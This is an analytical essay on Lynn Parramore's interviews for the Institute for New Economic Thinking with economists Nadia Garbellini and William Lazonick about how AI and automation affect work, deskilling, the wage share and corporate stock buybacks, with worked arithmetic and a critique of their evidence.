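# Lynn Parramore's interviews with economists on AI, automation and jobs

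## Lynn Parramore, her institute and the interviews

Lynn Parramore is a cultural historian and a senior research analyst at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a New York research institute that funds and publishes work critical of mainstream economics. Since August 2023 she has interviewed economists for INET's website about how AI affects jobs, pay and inequality. Her main interviewees are Nadia Garbellini of the University of Modena, who has talked to Italian workers about their experience of AI, and William Lazonick, an economist and business historian who blames American workers' poor pay on companies that put their share price first. In 2026 the work became part of an INET series, "AI and the Future of the American Worker".

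Both economists worry more about the quality of the work that remains, and who gets the money, than about machines leaving people without work. Garbellini declines to say whether AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and Lazonick thinks the disaster for workers happened forty years ago.

Parramore has spent much of her career in journalism and is not an economist. She took her doctorate at New York University and, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) biography *Lynn Parramore*, wrote *Reading the Sphinx* and edited *How the Occupy Movement Is Changing America*. An older biography, the World Economic Forum's *Lynn Parramore*, lists her as a media fellow at the Roosevelt Institute from 2009 to 2011, a co-founder of its blog, and a contributing editor at the news site AlterNet. In a conversation INET published in 2020, INET president Rob Johnson described her as a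 writer and "translator" who helps abstract economists reach other people.

Parramore has views of her own, and some of them predate the AI boom. In the spring of 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, she went on the radio programme CounterSpin to explain how hedge fund managers damage American companies by pushing them into stock buybacks. A buyback is a company's purchase of its own shares, which tends to raise their price. Buybacks are also central to Lazonick's case about AI, so she already shared much of his diagnosis when she interviewed him about the technology.

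### The institute

The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) came out of the 2008 financial crisis. According to its timeline *Reacting to the Crash*, it began with a meeting in Bedford, New York, about how economics should change after the crash. The financier George Soros, Johnson, the economist Roman Frydman and the economics editor Anatole Kaletsky took part, along with 25 people from universities, finance and the press. Soros then gave $50 million to found the institute. Jim Balsillie, then co-chief executive of the phone maker Research In Motion, added $25 million in 2011. In 2012 the venture capitalist William Janeway and his wife contributed another $25 million, and INET announced a further $50 million from Soros at the same time.

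In January 2022, the Open Society Foundations, Soros's philanthropic network, gave the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) $23.5 million, which both sides presented as a closing grant. In INET's press release, *OSF and INET Complete 12 Year Collaboration on New Economic Thinking* (2022), Johnson put the foundations' support since 2009 at $130 million. The donors' fortunes came from finance and technology, so INET's criticism of both industries is hard to read as a service to them.

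The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) calls itself nonpartisan and, in *This Is INET*, gives its purpose as developing ideas to "repair our broken economy" and make society more equal. The economist Andrés Velasco (2024), in *Who Needs a New Economic Paradigm?*, places it on the left. Both descriptions can be true, because an institute can stay independent of political parties and still have a political direction, and INET's is clear from its own pages. It also has ties to the economics establishment, having funded or worked with George Akerlof, James Heckman and Joseph Stiglitz, all winners of the Nobel prize in economics.

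The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) sets out its disagreements with mainstream economics most clearly in *How to Recognize New Economic Thinking*. It asks economists to take seriously that people decide under uncertainty, to put finance back into their models of the economy, to study history, and to treat the distribution of income and wealth as a core subject again. The last of these matters most for Parramore's interviews, which are mostly about who gets what. In the standard model of competitive markets, employers pay each worker the value of what one more hour of labour adds to output, which economists call its marginal product. INET argues that economists came to use this proposition to explain and justify whatever incomes people received, and so stopped asking how income is distributed.

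The 2022 release lists Lazonick among the leaders of INET-funded research and the authors in INET's book series. So when Parramore interviews him, an INET analyst is questioning an INET-funded researcher for INET's own site. This is not improper, but it means readers cannot count on her to find the weak points in his arguments.

### The pieces and their two forms

Four pieces carry most of the material:

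- 28 August 2023: Parramore's *Labor Economist: AI May Bring a Boom in Horrible Jobs*, an interview with Garbellini.
- 11 September 2023: Parramore's *How Shareholder Value Fixation Turns AI and Robotics into a Recipe for Failure*, an interview with Lazonick.
- Online by 31 August 2026: the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The AI Boom Runs on an Even More Dangerous Machine (Part 1)*, an essay that draws on a new conversation with Lazonick and promises a second part.
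- 30 September 2026: the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Everyone’s Asking the Wrong Questions About AI and Education*, an article by Parramore on children's security and the future workforce, from the same series as Part 1.

The dates of the 2023 interviews come from the Institute for New Economic Thinking's (INET's) list of her articles. The date given above for Part 1 is the latest on which it can have appeared, and its text doesn't identify the writer, an "I" who has "caught up with Lazonick". Parramore probably wrote it. She wrote for the same series a month later, and articles reposted on Brave New Europe's page *Lynn Parramore* show that she had already featured Lazonick in pieces on drug prices in March 2024 and tariffs in April 2025. However, INET has other writers who could have written Part 1.

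The Garbellini piece is the easiest to read critically. Parramore writes a short introduction, asks five questions, and prints the answers under the initials NG, so readers can see which claims are Garbellini's. Parramore also raises the opposing view by asking Garbellini what she makes of more hopeful economists.

Her 2023 interview with Lazonick has the same layout, but in four of her nine turns Parramore makes a point instead of asking a question, and Lazonick agrees. In one of these she recalls living in the Czech Republic just after the Iron Curtain fell, when telephones were scarce because the old regime had not wanted ordinary people to have them. She concludes that the issue is the system and not the technology. Lazonick says yes and moves on to the screenwriters' strike. Her conclusion is close to the thesis of the whole interview, though Lazonick's other answers make clear that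 he shares it. She never puts an objection to him.

Part 1 is written as an essay rather than as questions and answers. It runs to more than 2,000 words, nearly all in the writer's own voice, and the only extended quotation from Lazonick is about 70 words long. The writer sometimes attributes claims to him with phrases such as "as Lazonick sees it" or "he found", but often the reader has to work out whose claim it is. Lazonick warns that AI will "supercharge" the problem unless the law on how companies are run changes. The essay closes by stating that it is "already happening", but doesn't attribute this claim to anyone or offer evidence for it.

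Early in the essay, Thomas Ferguson, INET's research director, is charting how American income divides between labour and capital when he notices an unexpected drop in workers' share in 1999. He suspects that the cause is the doctrine that a company exists to enrich its shareholders. Later, the writer calls the same drop the "predictable result" of that doctrine. The essay gives a long and lively history of the doctrine in between, but doesn't test whether it caused the drop. Ferguson's hunch may be right, but the writer goes from presenting it as a hypothesis to presenting it as a finding without adding any evidence. That change would have been much easier to spot in a printed interview.

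### Productivity and the wage share

Ferguson's chart tracks the wage share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Economists also call it the labour share. Much of the argument depends on the wage share and on productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked.

The two have a simple relation. Write *Y* for total output, *L* for total hours worked and *w* for average hourly pay, including benefits. Workers together receive *w* × *L*, so the wage share is

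*wL* / *Y* = *w* / (*Y*/*L*),

which is hourly pay divided by productivity. If pay and productivity grow at the same rate, the share stays where it is. If productivity grows faster, the share falls, each year by roughly the difference between the growth rates.

Suppose an hour of work produces $100 of output and the worker receives $62 of it, a wage share of 62%. If productivity then grows 2% a year and hourly pay 1% a year (both invented rates), after ten years the hour produces about $121.90 and the worker receives about $68.50, which lowers the wage share to about 56%. The worker's pay has risen by about 10%, while the remainder, which goes to the owners of capital, has grown by about 41%, from $38 to about $53.40.

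Both sides can therefore describe the same ten years truthfully. An optimist will point out that pay went up, and a critic that most of the gain went elsewhere. When Garbellini tells Parramore that productivity increases in recent decades have gone along with a falling wage share, she is making the critic's point, and it does not imply that anyone's pay fell. (The comparison also requires the same price index for pay and output. If consumer prices rise faster than the prices of what firms produce, workers' purchasing power will lag behind productivity even with a constant wage share.)

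Arithmetic can't settle whether the wage share must fall when technology improves. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, the most common one in textbooks, the marginal product of an hour of labour is always the same fraction of average output per hour. If employers pay workers their marginal product, pay rises exactly in line with productivity and the wage share stays constant. But that result depends on the shape of the function. If new machines take over tasks that people used to do, the fraction can shrink, and the wage share will then fall even in a perfectly competitive market. So one can expect AI to lower the wage share without accepting any of Lazonick's claims about shareholders, and a falling share is not by itself evidence for his explanation.

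The wage share also doesn't show how wages are divided among workers, since a chief executive's salary counts as wages just as a cleaner's does. If AI widened the gap between highly skilled and less skilled workers, which is what Garbellini reports from her interviews, the wage share might not change.

Higher productivity alone does not determine whether the number of jobs rises or falls. Growth in hours worked roughly equals output growth minus productivity growth. If productivity rises 2% a year, employers need more hours if sales grow 3% and fewer if sales grow 1%. Predicting how AI will affect the number of jobs therefore requires a forecast of demand as well as productivity.

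### The optimistic case

Parramore sets out to answer the view, roughly, that AI will take over the dull parts of people's jobs, so that they produce more in an hour and get better pay and better work as a result. In her introduction to the Garbellini interview, she picks out the phrases "end of boring work" and "maximum productivity", which she credits only to "some". She responds by asking who productivity really benefits.

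Garbellini and Lazonick mostly grant that AI can raise output, but they deny that workers will see much of the gain under present arrangements. Garbellini also disputes the claim about dull work. INET has published a different objection as well. In *Russell's Teapot*, Servaas Storm (2026) predicts that the new AI tools will have disappointing effects on productivity across the economy, and that the boom cannot last. Storm is one of Ferguson's colleagues on the wage-share chart, so these are close associates, but their arguments are in tension. If Storm is right, there will be little new income to fight over, and the worry about who captures the gains from AI loses much of its force. Employers could still use the technology to cut pay or speed up work, but that would mostly redistribute existing income.

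The most careful optimist in the interviews is David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, whose predictions Parramore puts to Garbellini. Autor (2024) set out his case in full in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, about six months after that interview. He begins with computers, which were supposed to flatten economic hierarchies by giving everyone information. The opposite happened, because information is only an input into decisions and elite experts still made the decisions. He argues that AI can combine rules with acquired experience and so support the decision itself. That could let more people do work now done by a few highly paid professionals, such as doctors or lawyers.

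Autor describes an opportunity and does not say that the market will deliver it unaided. He was already worried in 2023 about AI making expertise less valuable, as Garbellini acknowledges in her answer. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider a wider range of futures, from gradual automation to human labour becoming entirely obsolete, and they think it very hard to know which occupations will thrive.

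## August 2023: Nadia Garbellini on AI and worse jobs

In late 2023 the economics institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (IE-UFRJ) used Parramore's interview with Garbellini as a text in its English exam for doctoral applicants. For one question in IE-UFRJ's *Seleção para o Doutorado 2023* (2023), candidates had to name the four main effects of AI on working conditions, which Garbellini identifies as deskilling, work intensification, workers' loss of control over production, and the tracking of individuals. Her evidence for all four comes from interviews with Italian metalworkers.

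### Four effects on the factory floor

Deskilling means that a job comes to need less knowledge and fewer decisions from the worker. The previous generation of metalworkers wrote the programs for their own numerically controlled machines, watched for small faults and stepped in when they thought it necessary. Garbellini tells Parramore that computer scientists and engineers now write the programs, many of them employed by the company that supplied the machine. The operator may not even choose which program to run. *Technical progress, organisational innovations and labour intensity* (Brondino, Gaddi and Garbellini, 2025) describes how he scans a barcode at his workstation and the machine downloads its instructions from a central server. Some workstations also have "poka-yoke" (foolproofing) systems, which show him which component to pick up and in what order.

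This intensifies work, because a machine that needs little attention leaves its operator free to run another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine produces one part every ten minutes and needs the worker for two of those minutes, to load and unload it. With one machine, he works for two minutes, waits for eight, and makes six parts an hour. With four machines, he works for eight minutes, waits for two, and makes 24 parts an hour. Brondino and colleagues call the share of workplace time spent working "saturation", and here it rises from 20% to 80%. He can't rest during the remaining two minutes because he has to watch all four machines for jams. Garbellini stresses the mental fatigue more than the physical.

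This worker also shows why she distrusts productivity figures. His output per hour has quadrupled, and nothing in that number records how tired he is. Brondino and colleagues add a more technical complaint about value added per hour, the usual measure. Value added *V* is the sum of wages *W* and profits *P*, so with *L* hours of work

*V*/*L* = *w*(1 + *e*),

where *w* is hourly pay and *e* is the ratio of profits to wages. (In the earlier example of an hour that produces $100 and pays $62, *e* is 38/62, or about 0.61.) They conclude that the measure mostly reflects profitability. That goes too far, because the equation holds whatever makes *V* rise, including a machine that really does produce more with less effort. But it does show that a rise in the figure can't, by itself, distinguish a better machine from a shorter wait.

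The third effect is on bargaining. A union can argue with a manager over how long a task should take. Now the machine's program sets the time, and management presents it as the objective result of data analysis, although people chose the parameters. *Industry 4.0 and Its Consequences for Work and Labour*, a 2018 field report by Gaddi, Garbellini and Garibaldo, points out that workers can negotiate with a human supervisor, who can make mistakes, but cannot dispute anything with a machine.

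Companies have also moved many functions out of the plant, so workers can no longer see the whole chain they belong to. Brondino and colleagues give the example of Magneti Marelli, an Italian maker of car electronics. Five days before final assembly in Germany, Porsche sends it the exact sequence of parts it wants, and Magneti Marelli has to rearrange workloads, teams and shifts to match. An Italian union can bargain with Magneti Marelli, but Porsche sets much of the pace of work.

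Companies can track workers without cameras. Each worker logs in at the start of the shift and each component carries a barcode, so the company can tell who ran which machine, how many cycles they started and whether they made a faulty part. The system also records maintenance workers' locations, and office software can log clicks and errors. Companies usually say that the purpose is to trace products, which may well be true. Gaddi and colleagues reply that nobody can separate the two uses, because the same record traces both the part and the worker.

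### The study behind the interviews

It is hard to tell from the interview where these findings come from. Garbellini starts with a 2020 European Commission document on AI in industry and then credits the metalworkers' complaints to "the report", which implies that the Commission collected them, but that is unlikely. The document appears to be a market analysis of three groups of industries and 21 uses of AI, which the European Cluster Collaboration Platform summarises in *Critical industrial AI applications to support during and after the COVID-19 crisis*. Later in the interview, Garbellini refers to "our interviews".

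The source is probably the article by Brondino and colleagues. It has the same findings and some of the same examples as the interview, and the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* received it on 30 May 2023, three months before the interview came out. The article reports on interviews carried out with Fiom-Cgil, the Italian metalworkers' union, in about 100 plants whose products range from motorcycles to semiconductors. It does not give the number of people interviewed.

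Their method is the "workers' inquiry", which Italian Marxists developed around 1960. Union delegates help set the aims and draw a rough map of their workplace. The researchers and delegates use the map to choose whom to interview, trying to cover every department and level of qualification. The interviews follow a loose outline, and the researchers write them up and agree on an interpretation with the delegates. This is a good way to learn how a barcode reader changes someone's day, but a poor way to learn how common the change is. The union helps choose the interviewees and interpret what they say, and there is no comparison group of plants without the technology. One of the three authors works in the union's research office.

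A more serious difficulty is that the interview is about AI but the article is about "Industry 4.0", the linking of machines, software and suppliers into one network, and lean production, which tries to eliminate every activity that adds no value, including waiting. The tools it describes are mostly planning software, barcode readers and programmable machines. A related inquiry around Bologna covered some of the firms in the 2018 report and included 148 hour-long interviews with workers. It also emphasised continuity, since new technology, according to *L'inchiesta* (2019), strengthens business models and ways of organising work that companies already had. So when Garbellini says "with AI", she is largely applying to AI what she learned about earlier systems. This is reasonable, since AI can also plan, monitor and set times, but her interviews did not test it. *L'Intelligenza Artificiale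 e l'organizzazione del lavoro nelle fabbriche digitali* (Como, 2026) has since studied AI itself, through focus groups with Fiom delegates from six large plants.

The 2018 report, which lists Garbellini under INET, also gives a more careful account of causes than the interview does. Across its 25 case studies, Gaddi and colleagues found that work had sped up, but they blamed new business models more than the machines, which only made the new pace possible. Many union representatives liked some of the new technology. Where the union was strong, companies automated differently, paid more attention to training and were more willing to inform workers' representatives. The motorcycle maker Ducati and the carmaker Lamborghini sometimes involved them in decisions. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, has also compared a large Belgian carmaker with a smaller Italian supplier to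 see how managers' choices shape the effects of AI systems that allocate and monitor work. If these choices matter this much, the four effects result from how companies use the technology, and companies could use it differently.

### Bad jobs more than lost ones

Asked whether AI will take jobs away, Garbellini says that industrial AI saves labour, so companies can expand production without expanding employment in proportion. But people also have to produce the AI, and training it takes a great deal of human work, so she makes no forecast. She fears a world of "underpaid, ignorant, politically naive, isolated workers" who make things they cannot afford to buy.

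Her agnosticism fits what she and her colleagues had seen. In 2018 Gaddi and colleagues reported no important effect on employment "so far" and no sign of coming layoffs. Companies were raising output without hiring and moving workers from automated tasks to other duties. The researchers expected most future job losses to come from offshoring, which the new systems make easier by letting a head office coordinate distant plants.

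Garbellini's interviews support the claim that some factory jobs have become narrower and more tiring, but not the fear that millions of people will end up poor and isolated in front of screens at home. Metalworkers are an odd group to infer that from. Parramore's headline, with its "boom in horrible jobs", reflects the fear rather than the interviews.

### Autor and the two experiments

When Parramore asks her about Autor's predictions, Garbellini criticises two 2023 studies that seemed to support them. Both studies tested tools that are now several generations old.

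*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, uses data on 5,179 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let the economists compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant followed agents' chats with customers and suggested replies. Agents who had it resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved.

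For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders rated the quality of their work 18% higher. People who had written badly without the tool gained the most from it.

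Garbellini objects that neither sample represents the labour market, because both come from technologically advanced services. She is right that nobody should generalise from call centres and office writing to everyone. But she misleadingly describes the subjects of the first study as "workers in a software company" using an old version of ChatGPT. The company did sell software, but the workers, many of them in the Philippines, answered customers' questions. Their assistant ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and they had it before ChatGPT existed. Such support work is much closer to the ordinary jobs she worries about than her phrase suggests.

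Garbellini's own sample, metalworkers in unionised northern Italian plants, does not represent the labour market either. Her interviews also lack a comparison group. The two studies compared people with and without the tool, so they are much better evidence of its effect on the people studied.

Garbellini contrasts the two studies with her own finding that AI is polarising the workforce, widening the gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers as the middle shrinks. She says this is also true in offices, and mentions computer-aided design and two ways of organising software work, Scrum and DevOps. But the article describes Scrum and DevOps as means of monitoring programmers, which is a separate problem from polarisation. The 2018 report describes polarisation as a likely future development. The interviews do show operators losing skilled tasks to programmers and engineers, which is one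 way the gap can widen, but they don't measure polarisation across the workforce.

Later studies of AI assistants mostly agree with the two experiments. In the final, 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond put the average gain at 15% and found that the best agents became slightly faster but their work got slightly worse. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. One exception is an earlier experiment with small businesses in Kenya, in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that advice from an AI mentor helped the stronger businesses and hurt the weaker ones, perhaps because it takes skill to know which advice to ignore.

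All of this concerns performance gaps between people doing the same work, while Garbellini is talking about gaps between different jobs, so both can be right. Narrowing the performance gaps may even help produce what she fears. If a novice with an AI assistant does nearly as well as a veteran, the employer has less reason to pay for the veteran's experience, and the veteran may see the change as deskilling.

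### Her remedies and "pro-worker AI"

Autor now makes much the same point. He told Frueh in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* that the devaluation of expertise concerns him more than any shortage of jobs. A translator displaced by a machine can find other work, but probably not work that pays as well. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technological change into five kinds: labour-augmenting, capital-augmenting, automating, expertise-levelling and new task-creating. They call only the creation of new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker". So narrower skill gaps, which sounded like good news for Autor's side in 2023, no longer count as clearly good for workers.

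Two of their invented examples are close to the case of Garbellini's metalworkers. One AI tool guides aircraft maintenance so closely that an untrained person with a screwdriver can do it. The other takes a trained technician's data, photographs and notes, asks questions and suggests what to test next. Either tool might get the plane flying again, but the first removes the airline's need for the technician's training, while the second makes that training more valuable. Garbellini's operators have, in effect, been given the first kind of tool.

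Garbellini agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues that technology has no fixed direction and that private companies will choose the wrong one if left alone, but they disagree on how much has to change. Garbellini argues that research must first return "fully under public control" and serve social and environmental goals. She also wants union representatives to have supervisory duties and a say in strategic decisions, beyond the right to information and consultation. Brondino and colleagues add that public companies could pursue these aims, so long as they don't imitate private ones. Acemoglu and colleagues would leave development largely in private hands and change the incentives through grants, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and protection for workers' expertise. Their nine policy directions include worker voice. Autor also told Frueh that he favours wage insurance, which makes up half the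 difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. A worker who went from $25 an hour to $15 would get an extra $5 an hour until the subsidy ran out.

Garbellini's most unusual proposal is that engineers should direct technical progress at reducing fatigue, energy use and pollution, even where that takes more working hours. In the invented factory, this could mean two machines per worker instead of four. Each worker would wait six minutes in every ten, and the company would need twice as many operators for the same output. She admits that costs would rise and that big companies would therefore resist, but she doesn't say whether customers, shareholders or taxpayers should pay. Brondino and colleagues think the trade-off could still be worthwhile where unemployment is high. It is much harder to defend where employers are short of workers, as Autor thinks American ones are.

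Garbellini's interviews expose a gap in the definition of pro-worker AI. The definition is about the value of skills, so it covers deskilling but largely leaves out pace and surveillance. An airline could give its technicians the better tool, making their expertise more valuable, and still make the job worse by assigning each of them twice as many planes and logging every minute.

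## 2023 to 2026: William Lazonick on share prices, pay and AI

An airline can choose to give its technicians better tools and then double their workload. Lazonick wants to explain why American companies so often make this kind of choice. He blames the doctrine that shareholders come first, which he calls "shareholder value ideology", and he expects companies to use AI to serve it, as they did with earlier technologies.

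### New technology, same employers

When Parramore interviewed him in September 2023, Lazonick drew mainly on the history of the car industry. American car workers, Black and white, lost ground in the 1980s, and he blames their employers rather than automation. Companies had begun to treat workers as an obstacle to profit, and found that they could hold down wages by getting rid of unions and using cheaper labour in the South. Meanwhile Japan, and then Germany, took the lead in making and using robots, although their factory workers had more secure jobs. Lazonick thinks this security helped, because workers who weren't afraid of losing their jobs shared what they knew with engineers, which gave both countries an advantage in the technology.

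This is the best argument in the interview, because workers fared differently with similar technology. It is evidence that robots don't have to make factory jobs insecure. It is weaker evidence about shareholder value, since German workers also had strong unions and seats on company boards.

Lazonick is more tentative about AI itself. He thinks it may differ from earlier machines because it can displace intellectual labour, and he describes ChatGPT as a way to turn a service into a good. A company that used to employ someone to write its press releases can have the software write them and employ someone to check them. He doesn't think that is bad in itself, as long as the writer can move to work that AI can't do. He suggested research, though AI can do more of that now than it could in 2023.

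He doubts that American companies will pay for that move, because their money goes into buybacks. Apple alone had spent over $610 billion on them since October 2012. He would rather Apple paid more to the government, which could fund retraining for everyone. His argument about AI in 2023 was mostly about employers, because the same people would control the new technology, with the same incentives as before.

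### How a share price could hold down pay

The 2026 essay gives the history behind those incentives. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) dates Part 1 to 10 August 2026 and Part 2 to 18 August on its *Business & Industry* page. Part 1 is almost entirely about the decades before AI. The argument about AI is in Part 2, whose summary contrasts Silicon Valley's promise of abundance with a corporate America "built for extraction". Lazonick's *Corporate Finance in the Theory of Innovative Enterprise* (2026), which INET helped to fund, explains the mechanism in much more detail.

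In the 1950s and 1960s, large American companies paid out a little over half of their profits as dividends. Lazonick argues that they used almost all the rest to develop new products and to pay and keep their employees, who could expect to spend a whole career with one company. (He adds that the main beneficiaries were white men.) He and Part 1 explain the change as follows:

1. In November 1982, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 10b-18. It protects a company that buys its own shares on the open market from charges of manipulating the price. Among other conditions, the company's purchases on any day must not exceed 25% of average daily trading over the previous four weeks. For Apple in December 2025, that limit was about $3 billion a day.
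2. In 1985, the economist Michael Jensen arrived at Harvard Business School with the message that managers were sitting on too much cash and should "disgorge" it to shareholders.
3. In 1990, Jensen and his colleague Kevin Murphy helped to popularise paying executives in shares. By 2024, the 500 highest-paid chief executives in Lazonick's data (he leaves out extreme cases such as Elon Musk) made $34.4 million each on average, 83% of it from stock options and awards.
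4. Executives now gained personally when the share price rose. They could push it up by buying back shares, and by laying people off and holding down wages to increase profits.

The rule, Jensen's campaign and the spread of share-based pay are well documented. It is less obvious that a buyback raises the share price. An invented company with 100 shares at $20 each is worth $2,000, including $100 of spare cash, and earns $100 a year. If it spends the spare cash on five of its own shares, it is worth $1,900 and has 95 shares left, which are still worth $20 each. But its earnings per share have risen from $1 to about $1.05. If investors keep paying 20 times earnings, the price rises to about $21.05. So a buyback raises the share price if investors watch earnings per share, or if the company's own buying pushes the price up. Lazonick calls this manipulation, and points out that executives know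 when the company is buying and can time their own sales.

If the company instead does no buybacks and cuts $10 from its wage bill without losing any output, its profit rises to $110 and, at 20 times earnings, its shares rise to $22. An executive who owns shares therefore has a reason to cut wages whether or not buybacks are legal. Lazonick wants to ban open-market buybacks, but on this arithmetic a ban alone would do little for workers. He also proposes changing what executives are paid for and putting representatives of workers, taxpayers, communities and consumers on company boards, and these changes matter more here. Garbellini's idea of public control over research goes much further.

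Lazonick also explains why executives who would rather invest may still agree to buybacks. In 2013 the investor Carl Icahn bought 0.9% of Apple for $3.6 billion and demanded that it repurchase $150 billion of shares. Even a stake that small can be a threat because, since 2003, the SEC has required mutual funds to vote the shares they hold, and an activist who wins over enough funds can remove the board. Apple greatly increased its buybacks, and Icahn sold his shares in 2016 at a profit of $2 billion. Lazonick compares the arrangement to a protection racket. None of Icahn's $3.6 billion had gone to Apple, which has raised money from the public stock market only once, in 1980.

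### Checking the numbers

The most striking statistic in Part 1 is wrong in two ways. According to the writer, Lazonick studied "more than 2,000" companies that stayed in the S&P 500 from 1981 to 2019, and found that buybacks went from 4% of their net income in the early 1980s to 62% by the late 2000s. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, so 2,000 cannot have stayed in it. Lazonick studied 216, all of them in the index in January 2020 and listed on a stock exchange since 1981. Their buybacks took 4.4% of net income in 1981–83 and 62.2% in 2017–19, a decade later than the essay has it. His figures for the years between are:

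| Period | Dividends, % of net income | Buybacks, % of net income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–84 | 48.3 | 8.6 |
| 1985–89 | 50.3 | 29.5 |
| 1990–94 | 53.9 | 20.5 |
| 1995–99 | 37.0 | 40.7 |
| 2000–04 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| 2005–09 | 40.7 | 54.8 |
| 2010–14 | 35.7 | 44.3 |
| 2015–19 | 50.5 | 61.7 |

The correct figure for the late 2000s is about 55% of earnings spent on buybacks. *Profits without Prosperity* (Lazonick, 2014) gives a similar figure of 54% for 449 companies from 2003 to 2012. The period matters because Lazonick attributes the 2015–19 peak partly to the Republican tax cuts of December 2017.

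These mistakes are the essay's, not Lazonick's. The rise is real and extends beyond his 216 old companies. Among non-financial companies listed on American exchanges, buybacks rose from 4.8% of operating income before 2000 to 21.2% in 2000–17, while dividends hardly changed, according to NBER's *Buybacks, Dividends, and Internal Corporate Investment*.

Net income is what remains after a company has paid its wages and, under American accounting rules, nearly all of its research costs. A company that pays 100% of it to shareholders may still have spent heavily on engineers that year. Lazonick wrote in 2014 that buybacks and dividends left little profit for investment or higher incomes. He was right about the profit, but companies had already deducted much of the spending he cares about when calculating it.

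Fried and Wang (2018), of Harvard, accept that S&P 500 companies made huge payouts to shareholders, totaling $7 trillion between 2007 and 2016, or over 96% of net income. They object that this total ignores the shares that companies issue. If a company buys back $10 billion of shares and issues $6 billion, for example, its net payout is $4 billion. Many of the new shares go to employees as pay. These shares bring in little cash, but without them the company would probably have had to offer higher salaries, so on this view part of the payout to shareholders is an indirect way of paying staff.

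Lazonick replies that the companies he has studied bought back vastly more shares than they issued to employees. If so, employee pay can explain only a small part of their buybacks, although companies also issue shares for other reasons. He also argues that share awards should make people work better and so raise the share price without the company having to spend cash. This is less convincing, because an employer can't count on better work to cover the cost of the awards.

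Shareholders can put the cash they receive into younger companies that need it more, and Lazonick grants that the stock market has financed one such industry, biotechnology, on a large scale. His Apple history shows that Icahn's money did not reach Apple, but it does not show what shareholders did with the money Apple paid them. Nor can anyone tell from the totals alone whether high payouts are good or bad. The economists whose work the NBER page summarises say that high payouts are good if the company would have wasted the money and bad if it would have used it well.

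### Boeing

Lazonick thinks Boeing had an obvious better use for the money it paid to shareholders. In The American Prospect's *Boeing 737 MAX 8*, he and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç write that the company announced the 737 MAX in 2011 and had more than 2,500 orders, worth an estimated $140 billion, by the end of 2012. With years of income apparently secure, management began paying out very large sums in 2013, including about $43 billion on buybacks by early 2019. Common Dreams, using Lazonick's data, puts buybacks and dividends together at 121% of profits.

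The MAX was a re-engineered version of an old plane. According to Common Dreams, Boeing saved $7 billion by not designing a new one, roughly what it spent on buybacks each year. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The share price kept climbing after the first crash. Azinheira (2025) records in *A Journey into Boeing's Turbulent Route* that it peaked at $440.62 on 1 March 2019. Boeing was still buying its own shares the following week, days before the second crash, according to Part 1.

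Like Lazonick, Catchpole blames a shareholder-first culture in *The forces behind Boeing's long descent*, a *Fortune* article. But Boeing chose to re-engineer the 737 two years before the big buybacks started, so the dates don't support the claim that buybacks used up the money for a new plane. A preoccupation with the share price could have caused both decisions, and so could the wish to respond quickly to Airbus, which was already selling a re-engined rival. The buybacks are stronger evidence against Boeing for the years after 2013, when it could have spent more on engineers and testing. Even then, the evidence is about safety and has little bearing on pay.

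### The 1999 drop and its rivals

Part 1 relies on a drop in the wage share to connect buybacks with pay across the whole economy. Ferguson noticed the drop while making his chart with Storm and Jie Chen. He had expected the biggest falls in the turmoil of the 1980s or after 2002, when Chinese imports surged, but this drop came in 1999, too early for those imports to have caused it. He thought trade agreements such as NAFTA had played some part but could not explain such a sharp break. The year 1999 was also close to the peak of the dot-com boom, when share prices preoccupied executives more than ever before.

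Timing can rule out causes that came later, but it can't show which of the earlier ones was responsible. By 1999, Rule 10b-18 was 17 years old, and Jensen and Murphy's case for share-based pay was nine years old. Lazonick's table gives Ferguson some support, because buybacks doubled as a share of net income between the early and late 1990s. But they also more than tripled in the late 1980s, so a fair test would be whether the wage share fell then too, and whether the companies that bought back the most shares held pay down the most. Causation may also run the other way. If pay lags behind productivity for any reason, companies have more profit to distribute, and buybacks go up.

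Automation is one rival explanation for a falling wage share. Trade is another, since it can move labour-intensive work abroad or weaken the workers who remain. A third is the growth of dominant firms. If two companies have equal incomes, and one pays out 70% in wages while the other pays 40%, their combined wage share is 55%. If the second grows until it earns 70% of their total income, the combined share falls to 49%, although neither company has cut the share it pays its workers. Technology companies with high profits and relatively few employees could lower the wage share in this way without any change of ideology.

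Lazonick's general reply is that pay depends on how companies treat their employees, not on supply and demand in the labour market. The companies he means, those with at least 500 American employees, make up 0.33% of firms but employ 54.1% of the country's business-sector workers. They are big enough that his explanation could be right, but size alone doesn't make it better than the others.

Of Lazonick's rivals, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group that favours stronger unions, comes closest to his view. It agrees that technology is not to blame for poor pay, and instead blames employers' power. Changing jobs is hard because it may mean a new commute, new childcare and a new health plan, so employers can pay less than a competitive market would require. The institute says policymakers made this worse by failing to protect union organising, leaving the minimum wage unchanged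 for long periods and tolerating high unemployment.

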